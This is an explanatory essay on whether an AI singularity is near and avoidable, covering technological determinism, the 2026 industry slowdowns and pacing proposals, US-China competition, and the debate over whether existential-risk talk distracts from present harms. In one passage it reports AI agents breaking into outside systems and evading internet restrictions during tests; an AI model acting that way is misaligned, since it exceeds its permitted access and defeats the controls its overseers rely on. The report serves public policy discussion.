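The results of 2026 make it more likely that a singularity is near. An outside estimate that AI is already speeding up the development of better AI is stronger evidence than the existence of systems that program well. The estimate also surprised informed people. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Pinker's flat dismissal in 2008 no longer fairly describes the evidence. Still, a twofold acceleration at one company, which outsiders cannot fully check, does not show when a singularity might happen or that β is below 1.

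The case for inevitability gains much less. If somebody proved that β was below 1, people could predict what would happen if they kept running the loop, but not whether they would keep running it. In their June essay, Clark and Favaro wrote that full recursive self-improvement had not happened and was not inevitable. Clark has also given developers a reason to hesitate. If a method of keeping AI systems to their intended goals is 99.9 per cent accurate, and its errors accumulate each time one system trains the next, its accuracy falls to about 95 per cent after 50 generations and about 60 per cent after 500. A company that took this calculation seriously might refuse to let its systems train their successors unsupervised, even if it knew how to make them do so.

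## Whether the course of technology can be chosen

A company that refuses to let AI systems train their successors gives up an advantage that its rivals may take. Vinge thought somebody would always take it, so refusing would change only who did so first. Pinker and Lanier deny that technology leaves people so little choice. Scholars of technology have debated the question for decades, and in 2026 the leading AI companies tested it in practice by trying to slow down.

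### Kinds of technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society, leaving little to human choice. It has few declared supporters. The political scientist Allan Dafoe complained in a 2015 article that scholars used the term mainly to dismiss one another's claims. He preferred to apply it to any theory that puts more weight than usual on technology's independence and on its power to shape society, which makes determinism a matter of degree.

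In the strictest version of technological determinism, only one course is possible. Bruce Bimber, another political scientist, described it in a 1994 essay as the claim that the past and the laws of nature together fix the order of inventions, and that each invention forces society to adapt. He thought only this version deserved to be called determinism. People also use the word when a society values efficiency above everything else, or when an invention has effects nobody foresaw. Bimber objected that a society devoted to efficiency is still guided by human values, and that unforeseen effects are evidence of ignorance rather than of a fixed course.

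A weaker version of technological determinism holds that people can choose, but that some choices leave them at a disadvantage against competitors. The economist Robert Heilbroner moved towards this view in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that inventions come in a rough order because each needs the knowledge, skills and materials that earlier ones supplied. But he thought machines shaped society most strongly in one period, when capitalism had freed technical change from earlier restraints and the institutions for guiding it were still primitive. If he was right, stronger institutions would give people more control.

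Determinism can also become true because people believe it. The historian Leo Marx wrote in 2010 that "technology, as such, makes nothing happen," a passage Schneider quotes in *Shells and peripherals*. Marx thought that people who treat technology as an agent excuse themselves from making difficult decisions. Dotson (2015) examined how people come to see certain technologies as unavoidable, and extended the analysis to Silicon Valley's talk of "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors should not need approval before trying something.

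The belief that a technology cannot be stopped can be false when people adopt it and true afterwards. Suppose 60 per cent of voters favour limits on some technology and 40 per cent oppose them. If half of those in favour think that no limit could work and do not vote, the limits lose by 40 to 30, and the result seems to confirm that nobody could have stopped the technology.

### How competition narrows the choice

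Dafoe's own theory, which he called military-economic adaptationism, explains how societies could be free to choose and still end up in much the same place. It has four steps:

1. Societies differ in the technologies they adopt and in the laws and customs that go with them.
2. Some of these combinations bring more wealth or military strength than others.
3. Societies with the stronger combinations conquer, outgrow or outbid the rest, unless the rest copy them.
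4. The arrangements that survive come to resemble one another, whether or not most people wanted them.

Japan's history with guns fits these steps well. In the seventeenth century its Tokugawa rulers restricted gunmaking, and the country's firearms changed little for two hundred years. Japan was at peace and had little contact with foreign powers, so the restriction did it almost no harm. In 1853 American warships arrived to demand access to its ports. Within about twenty years a new government was conscripting an army and equipping it with modern rifles.

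The pressure may take a long time to have much effect. If two countries start with equal economies and one adopts a technology that raises its growth from 2 to 4 per cent a year, its economy will be only 21 per cent larger than the other's after ten years, but about twice as large after 35 years and seven times as large after a century. Someone who studies the first ten years will find politicians and inventors making real choices, but over the whole century they will find that countries had to adopt the technology or fall behind. Dafoe thought that determinists and their critics could both be right, because they often study change at different scales.

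The more powerful a technology is, the sooner a country that forgoes it will come under pressure to adopt it. If AI raised one country's growth to 30 per cent a year while a rival with an equally large economy grew at 3 per cent, the first economy would be twice as large in about three years. People who expect a singularity therefore have a particular reason to doubt that one country could forgo AI alone for long.

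But competition favours a technology only if those who adopt it benefit. A government would gain no advantage over its rivals by building a machine it would lose control of, though it might build one anyway if it misjudged the danger. People also decide what they compete for and under which rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money", which is close to Dafoe's mechanism. But he also insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

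### The argument from simultaneous invention

Determinists' best historical evidence is that people have often made the same invention independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Peoples in the Americas also developed farming, cities and writing without help from the rest of the world.

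The writer Kevin Kelly built a theory on such cases in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He compared inventions to eyes, which evolved independently in many kinds of animal because light makes them useful. More than twenty people had made some kind of incandescent bulb before Thomas Edison. Kelly thought somebody was bound to invent the electric light, but that it was not inevitable how it would be designed, who would own it or who could afford it. He thought bans usually only delay a technology, and advised people to concentrate on shaping it.

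The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, went further in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They compared humanity to a stream running into a valley rather than a captain steering a ship, and argued that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed where civilization is going. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who also accepts a good deal of technological determinism, distinguishes two claims in the essay. The essay argues at length that technology determines how societies turn out, but offers less than two paragraphs, and no evidence, for its claim that a highly automated world will be a very good one. Mechanize has a commercial interest in both claims, which is a reason to examine its examples carefully but does not make the claims false.

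Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one inventor's refusal makes little difference. Suppose ten teams are working on a device and each has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89 per cent, and it falls only to 87 per cent if one team gives up. But if a shared rule or a shortage of materials cuts every team's chance to 2 per cent, the overall chance drops to 18 per cent. If Bell had died in 1875, the telephone would hardly have been delayed, but we cannot infer from this what a worldwide agreement against telephones would have done.

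The lists also include only things that people did invent. They leave out the devices that several people might have made if their societies had wanted them, and nobody can count those. Peoples in ancient Mexico invented the wheel and put it on small clay figures, but it changed very little because they did not use it for transport, probably for lack of large animals to pull carts.

AI developers fit the pattern of simultaneous invention fairly well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the American AI companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). If one company closed, the others would probably produce similar systems soon. But unlike the ten teams, these companies watch one another closely, so their efforts are not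 independent. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence, it induces others to race too. If a leading company slowed down, its rivals might therefore slow down as well.

### Pinker's charge of determinism

In his 2019 essay Pinker accused people who warn of technological catastrophe of determinism. He thought they overlooked or badly underestimated the norms and institutions that societies use to control technology. His main example was surveillance. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, who had made the chatbot ELIZA, told a class that included Pinker not to work on speech recognition, because governments would use it only to spy on people. Pinker argued in the essay that differences in technology explain almost none of the variation in freedom of thought across times and places.

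Pinker pointed out that governments burned heretics and jailed Enlightenment thinkers when people communicated by quill pen, while in the much more connected twenty-first century, comedians ridicule the US president every night. He also noted that the countries with the most advanced technology tend to score highest for democracy and human rights, while many poor dictatorships routinely jail their critics. Rich countries could have put a government camera in every bar and bedroom long ago, he argued, but democratic governments had neither the will nor the means to impose that on their citizens.

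The cameras are a good counterexample to strict inevitability, since they were available and affordable but still did not spread to bedrooms. Pinker's comparison between countries is weaker. If repression tends to keep a country poor, and poor countries buy less technology, the most repressive governments will often have the least equipment even if that equipment makes repression easier. China also fits his argument poorly, because it combines advanced surveillance technology with severe limits on dissent.

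Technology can also make repression possible where only the cost had prevented it. A government that wanted to listen to one hour of telephone calls a day from each of ten million people would need 1.25 million people working eight-hour shifts. With good speech recognition, it would need mostly computers. Its wish to listen would still come from its institutions, but the technology would make the listening possible. Weizenbaum was right that speech recognition could be used this way, though he was wrong that it had no other use.

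Institutions also need time to respond. Voters can object to cameras because companies install them gradually and people can remove them. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve so quickly that a law that took two years to pass might apply to obsolete machines. Pinker's argument therefore works better against the fear of a gradual slide into tyranny than against the fear of a sudden loss of control.

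The singularity thesis does not depend on determinism either. Chalmers explicitly allows that people could deliberately prevent superintelligence. Pinker's advice about an all-powerful machine is "Don't build one", and many people who fear such machines recommend the same. Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean helped write *AI 2027*, which forecasts a very fast intelligence explosion, and all three now publish proposals for slowing AI down. They would have no reason to do so if they thought the outcome was fixed. Warnings like theirs are also one way that people in the institutions Pinker describes learn that there is something to control.

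Lanier insists that people make technology, which also leaves room for choice, but we can infer little from it about how much any group of people can decide. A Hoover Institution page similarly claims that AI's meaning depends on the uses people design, and so "we are still driving the story". People who can choose how to use a machine may still have no say in whether somebody builds it.

### Technologies that people have restrained

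Human cloning is the standard example of a technology that people could pursue but do not. In 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned human cloning, and nearly thirty years later nobody has produced a verified human clone. Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so the obstacle is probably not just technical.

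A determinist can answer that human cloning was never worthwhile. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 reconstructed eggs, and doctors could not accept anything like that failure rate in people. Couples who have trouble conceiving have other treatments, and no army or industry would gain much from cloned babies. Companies do sell clones where customers want them and the law permits it, including cloned pets and polo ponies. The absence of human cloning refutes the claim that people will do whatever is possible, but it hardly tests Dafoe's mechanism.

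Cases in which somebody had more to gain are a better test.

| Technology | What users could gain | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gene editing of embryos | Children protected against some diseases | He Jiankui announced the first such births in 2018; a Chinese court jailed him |
| Biological weapons | Military strength | Most countries joined a 1972 ban; the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
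| National missile defences | Protection from nuclear attack | A US-Soviet treaty limited them from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| CFCs, gases for refrigerators and spray cans | Cheap cooling and convenient products | Governments agreed limits in 1987 and later ended almost all production |

CFCs are the most encouraging case, because they were banned even though companies were making money from them. The gases damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers found substitutes, so customers did not have to give up their refrigerators. Cheating could also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one of the banned gases. Researchers later traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

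The ban on biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union violated it in secret. The treaty on missile defences lasted thirty years, but it ended when one side thought it had more to gain by leaving. These cases fit Dafoe's theory fairly well. Restraint lasts longer when breaking it brings little advantage or when others can see who is breaking it.

AI systems bring large profits and perhaps military strength, and they have no substitute, so they are much harder to restrain than CFCs. But training the most capable models takes huge data centres and specialized chips from a few manufacturers, which are easier to monitor than a small laboratory growing bacteria. Once trained, a model is a file that thieves can copy, so an agreement would have its best chance of working before and during training.

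### The attempts to slow down in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems during tests or got around restrictions on their internet access. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", as Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) recounts.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the limited ones of the time. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough to learn from, and he believed an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed outside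 evaluators with access similar to an employee's at each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models that month. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the break at 11 days. If AI systems' time horizons double every four months, 11 days is about 9 per cent of the doubling time. By late November the company had released new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

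In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop developing models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. As Dafoe's theory predicts, the company withdrew its promise of restraint because others might not join it. But on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and for longer if its safety work was not ready. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese developers. The company gave up that time although its American rivals were close behind.

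The delay is narrower than a pause because Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models but continued smaller research projects, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before a newly trained model that advances its capabilities may help to develop a more powerful one. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait may be shorter because it wants to start with a short trial, but it may also be shorter because a company will accept more restraint when its competitors have to accept it too.

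Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. The company proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and these limits could rise as safeguards improve. One measure would be perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of text. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, give their wish to keep people in control as a reason both to continue building AI and to limit it.

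Whether common standards would be enough depends on what the companies want. Suppose a company values slowing down together at 3, racing together at 2, and slowing down alone at 1. If it values racing alone at 4, it will race whatever its rival does, and only an outside penalty can stop it. If it values racing alone at 2.5 or less because of the danger, it will slow down as long as it trusts its rival to do the same. The companies' public statements imply that they are in the second position. Outside evaluators would then help a great deal, because they could confirm that a rival was keeping its word.

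Such statements are easy to make, however. Karpf points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in the lead has more to gain from a general slowdown than one catching up. Karpf objects to leaving pacing to the industry, though he does not conclude that pacing itself is a bad idea.

### The US government and competition with China

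US President Donald Trump refused to impose a slowdown. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he said all the country needed was a smart president. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) explains that Trump sees leadership in AI as central to the competition with China. In November Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

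Yet Trump was willing to intervene to get the speed he had chosen, and his administration was already influencing where the technology went. Days before the speech, it had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips in several other countries. It had also reached a voluntary agreement with leading developers on safety controls and set up a channel with China for reporting incidents.

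If Washington assumes that China will never slow down, it has no reason to slow down itself, and China can cite American behaviour as a reason to continue. The assumption might be true, but both governments would behave the same way if it were false and neither tested it.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests the assumption that Chinese developers would keep up their present pace if American ones slowed down. It estimates that they are about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They can follow it by training their models on the outputs of American ones, adopting methods that others have already proved, and reading or stealing research. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese developers would have to wait for it too.

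Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead by more, but perhaps by less than people expect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its computing power falls back by only about 0.3 of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would probably use up only part of the American lead. The estimate is uncertain, and China could respond by investing more. Even so, the estimate weakens the claim that any American restraint would give China the lead.

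Amodei (2026) and Lifland (2026) both accept that competition limits what one country can do. They disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs, and therefore how long the lead would have to last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress. Since the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, he wants it to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

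In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a smaller first step for the United States. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, auditors would check the figures, and a cap would move much of it from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. In their example, a company reduces the share it uses to improve capabilities from 64 to 19 per cent. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they consider too little by itself. Townhall's columnist rejects the call to pace the frontier but makes a similar proposal, that companies commit at least 75 per cent of their computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public, and stop racing towards recursive self-improvement.

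Political support for stronger limits has also grown. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. In November the Democrats won the midterm elections decisively, and shares in AI-related companies fell sharply as investors anticipated tighter rules. But a banker interviewed in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) expected little near-term effect, because the data centres already under construction should keep new models coming through 2028. If he is right, the new Congress will have more influence over data centres that companies have not yet begun to build.

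## Whether talk of a singularity distracts from present harms

Warnings about superintelligence lay behind many of the bills, letters and pauses of 2026. Some critics think such warnings do damage even when they are sincere, because people who worry about a future catastrophe neglect the harm that AI is doing now. Dennett made this complaint for Edge in 2015, and Pinker has argued that dwelling on apocalyptic threats has costs of its own. The distraction claim, as people now call it, has four premises:

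1. Attention is limited.
2. Talk of a singularity, or of AI catastrophe, takes a notable share of it.
3. That share would otherwise go to harms that AI is already causing.
4. Those harms deserve it more.

Talk of a singularity distracts from present harms only if it takes attention that those harms would otherwise have received. Someone who reads an article about superintelligence might otherwise have read about football, in which case the article has not distracted them from biased software.

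Attention can mean public concern, press coverage, research money or lawmakers' time, which are not all limited in the same way. A parliament has a fixed number of sitting days, so spending a day on one bill leaves less time for others. But a person can become more worried about two things at once. Talk of a singularity could therefore distract parliaments from present harms without distracting the public.

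Talk of a singularity could distract from present harms whether or not a singularity will happen, so showing that it distracts is no evidence against one. But evidence about the singularity does affect the distraction claim, because the more likely a catastrophe is, the harder it is to show that present harms deserve more attention than it does.

### Critics from 2008 to 2025

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made an early version of the claim in *Singular Simplicity* (2008), part of the IEEE Spectrum report that carried Pinker's remarks. He accused believers of abducting "the moral imagination into a speculative no-man's-land". One example was communication between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send a computer two bits a minute this way, and four years later they could send 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. Enthusiasts projected that the method would be as fast as speech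 by 2020. Nordmann objected that users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and that nobody understood how thoughts correspond to events in the brain well enough to remove that effort.

Nordmann's other example was a chip that makes many measurements from one drop of blood. People had begun to debate what would happen when doctors routinely told patients about incurable diseases they were going to develop. He replied that doctors already had more data than they could use, and that societies should discuss the problems of changes already under way.

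He was right that ethicists can waste time on dilemmas that never arise, but his examples are less remote than he suggested. Doctors had faced the second dilemma since the 1990s, when a genetic test for Huntington's disease became available. In 2023 two American teams used brain implants to let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. Work on the ethics of such implants was not wasted, even though the enthusiasts got the date wrong.

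The dispute intensified in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, replied three days later in a statement from DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute. They wrote that it is dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They thought the letter ignored several harms: companies exploit workers and take people's data, synthetic media spread, and power becomes concentrated among a few people. They wanted regulators to make developers disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products produce.

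The statement goes too far when it says that the letter addressed none of these harms, because it also endorses the letter's proposal to watermark AI-generated media, which is a remedy for one of them. But its complaint about priorities does not depend on that claim. Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, put the complaint more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

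In a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to the summary in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), the journal also argued that stories about all-powerful AI encourage nations to race for it and let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the discussion of risks and rules.

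Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have made the fullest case that such talk distracts from present harms. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they cited wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) attacks both "doomers", who expect AI to destroy humanity, and "boosters", who expect AI to save it. According to net.wars' review of the book, they see the two camps as alike because both ignore the harms taking place now. In a passage quoted by Eye magazine, they say that people who care about humanity's future should be campaigning to cut carbon emissions, but that the industry is rushing to build larger models that use more energy.

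That last point is a good criticism of the companies but a poor one of the many doomers who want the rush to stop. The pause letter called for this. Bender and Hanna are also confident that the catastrophe is a fantasy partly because they think language models cannot reason, a view that the mathematical results of 2026 make hard to maintain. Those results don't affect their evidence about wrongful arrests, because an innocent person can go to jail whether or not the software reasons.

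### Whether the talk serves AI companies

Bender and Hanna add that talk of extinction helps AI companies, because a product that might end the world sounds impressive and regulators who study imaginary scenarios have less time to address wage theft. They point to the summer of 2023, when AI companies met President Joe Biden and made voluntary commitments that Bender and Hanna call toothless. A review in Scroll.in goes further, saying the hype is meant to distract people. Lanier had also argued that mystifying AI benefits whoever owns the largest computers.

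Swoboda and colleagues doubt that this would be a sensible strategy. Tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and a company that tells lawmakers its product could kill everyone is inviting them to regulate it. They also cite whistleblowers who alleged in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that wanted the public to dwell on such risks would have little reason to do this. (One of the co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, so this reply is not disinterested either.)

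In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, over the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Their opposition fits a narrower version of the charge, that companies may gain from warnings that lead only to voluntary promises but resist warnings that lead to binding law. A warning can still be true if a company benefits from it.

### What people worry about

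Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction make people less concerned about AI's present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not influence the answers.

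Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If the distraction claim is right, people who read about extinction should give present harms lower ratings. The table shows how their ratings of present harms changed. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

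| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

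Six of the seven changes go against the distraction claim, though only one of the six is significant. The exception, a fall in perceived impact in the second study, only just misses significance and did not recur in the third, which had more participants. The third study's figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely there, but a small one remains possible. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

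In every group in the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They also rated the impact of both about the same, which is odd if they took the words literally, since human extinction would be far worse than biased hiring. Their impact ratings may reflect how seriously they took a subject more than how much damage they expected.

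These experiments count against the claim about public concern, at least over the short term. They measured people's answers after reading five headlines once, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. Someone can also rate two dangers nine out of ten each, whereas a city council cannot spend the same money on both. The researchers also measured support for a petition and for AI policies, but they used the ratings to test the distraction claim. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems, which is a fair summary. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, overstates the result when it says that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

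Warnings of extinction may also have too little effect on the public to distract it much. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting political action, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the danger with their own lives. In their test on 1,063 people, concern rose when messages mentioned jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers work for advocacy groups, and their result suggests that a campaign that spends its budget on extinction messages may be wasting its effort, even if it doesn't distract the public from other concerns.

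### What newspapers cover

The distraction claim is more plausible for news coverage, because a newspaper has limited space and staff. The claim seems to have had some merit in early 2023. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes studies from that period that found extreme utopian and dystopian depictions of AI, and often sensational British headlines.

Larger studies of the following period had different results. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 12,385 articles that reported harms or risks and sort them into seven categories. For six of the categories, the table gives the highest share reached in any country. One article can fall into several categories.

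| Subject | Country with the highest share | Share of its articles |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harms | South Africa | 44.6% |
| Misuse by malicious people | Australia | 38.6% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | Israel | 25.9% |
| Misinformation | Australia | 21.9% |
| Safety, failures and limitations of AI systems | Israel | 21.4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | United Kingdom | 10.8% |

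The safety category includes stories about AI escaping human control, but also stories about chatbots that break down or are easy to trick. Stories about loss of control must therefore make up less than the 20 per cent recorded for the whole category in the United States. Their share also depends on the outlet. Strongly right-leaning American outlets covered safety mainly in terms of mass harm and extinction, while strongly left-leaning ones wrote more about unreliable systems.

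In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), the same researchers sorted news coverage from 27 countries into six categories of AI risk. Existential risk ranked fifth in amount of coverage, ahead of only environmental risk, which is one of the harms that Bender and Hanna say people neglect. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading American newspapers emphasized everyday uses and current effects of AI over speculative futures.

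*WHO and artificial intelligence* (2025), a paper on global health, takes the opposite view, saying that public debate largely reproduces "strong" narratives about AI. But its definition of "strong" covers any account of AI as a powerful force whose harms need urgent action, which would include many articles about job losses.

This evidence weakens the second premise as it applies to press coverage since 2023. It is incomplete because Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they identified, and many of the rest were behind paywalls. Counting articles also gives a front-page story about extinction the same weight as a short item about a chatbot.

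If present harms get too little coverage, industry publicity may be a more likely cause than fear of a singularity. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of the British press led by J. Scott Brennen. Nearly 60 per cent of articles about AI focused on industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

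Dennett's worry, people's reliance on machines, comes last in the six-country study. Only 9.3 per cent of the articles covered over-reliance, unsafe use or loss of human agency, so he was right that the subject gets little notice. But newspapers gave far more space to fraud, jobs and bias than to a machine takeover, so if anything crowded out his concern, it was more plausibly coverage of these present harms than talk of a takeover.

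### Research money and laws

Research on catastrophic risks takes money from research on present harms only if the funder would otherwise have spent it there. Suppose a research council has £10 million for studying AI's effects on society and spends £3 million of it on catastrophic risks. That leaves £3 million less for studies of present harms. But if the £3 million comes from a donor who wants to prevent human extinction and would otherwise have funded pandemic research, studies of present harms lose nothing.

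Critics sometimes say that talk of all-powerful AI also attracts investment. Swoboda and colleagues note that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better. They also point out that AI ethics organizations have continued to receive money. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an organization's income can rise by less than it would have without competition from work on catastrophic risks. Income that rose from £10 million to £15 million, for example, might otherwise have reached £18 million.

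The critics have a better example in Britain, where the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's work and took attention away from a present harm. But its new priorities included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms, so fear of a singularity cannot explain the whole change.

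*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a House of Lords committee's view that fears about human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. Its warning shows that some legislators wanted to guard against distraction, but not that distraction had occurred.

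California's record goes against the claim. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks but signed several on deepfakes and other fake content, as Swoboda and colleagues report. In the autumn of 2025 he signed two laws that the legislature had passed in the same session, one on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and, two weeks later, one on companion chatbots. One state's record cannot settle the matter for every legislature, but it shows that lawmakers can deal with both subjects at once.

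In the United States, opposition to regulation has been a bigger obstacle to federal action on AI's present harms than distraction by talk of a singularity. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and required developers to report on their most powerful models. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, ending both kinds of protection.

International meetings are a possible exception. The British government's summit of November 2023 emphasized existential risk, and Swoboda and colleagues defend that emphasis by comparing the meeting to a climate summit, which puts global warming ahead of local air pollution. The comparison is imperfect because companies sell the same AI products in many countries, so bias and disinformation also suit international talks.

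### Shared remedies and the reverse charge

Many opponents of the distraction claim reject its third premise because they think work on one kind of harm helps with the other. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 article for TIME, Brauner and Chan argue that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. An auditor who can inspect a company's models might find that they discriminate against some borrowers and also that they deceive their testers. The documentation and liability that the DAIR statement demands would also be useful to people who fear an AI takeover.

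The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly give an example of a shared cause in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They suggest that if algorithms designed to addict people to their devices are damaging mental health, those algorithms also make it harder for society to deal with every other threat. Price and Connelly, who have each led Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk or a related institute, call it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once.

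But some remedies help with only one kind of harm. A limit on computing power for the largest models would do nothing about a small face-recognition program that leads police to the wrong man. When Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, he similarly said that it overlooked smaller, specialized models that could be just as disruptive. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be trade-offs, since removing biased material from training data might do little to prevent a catastrophe. Regulators also have limited staff, so they have to choose which harms to work on.

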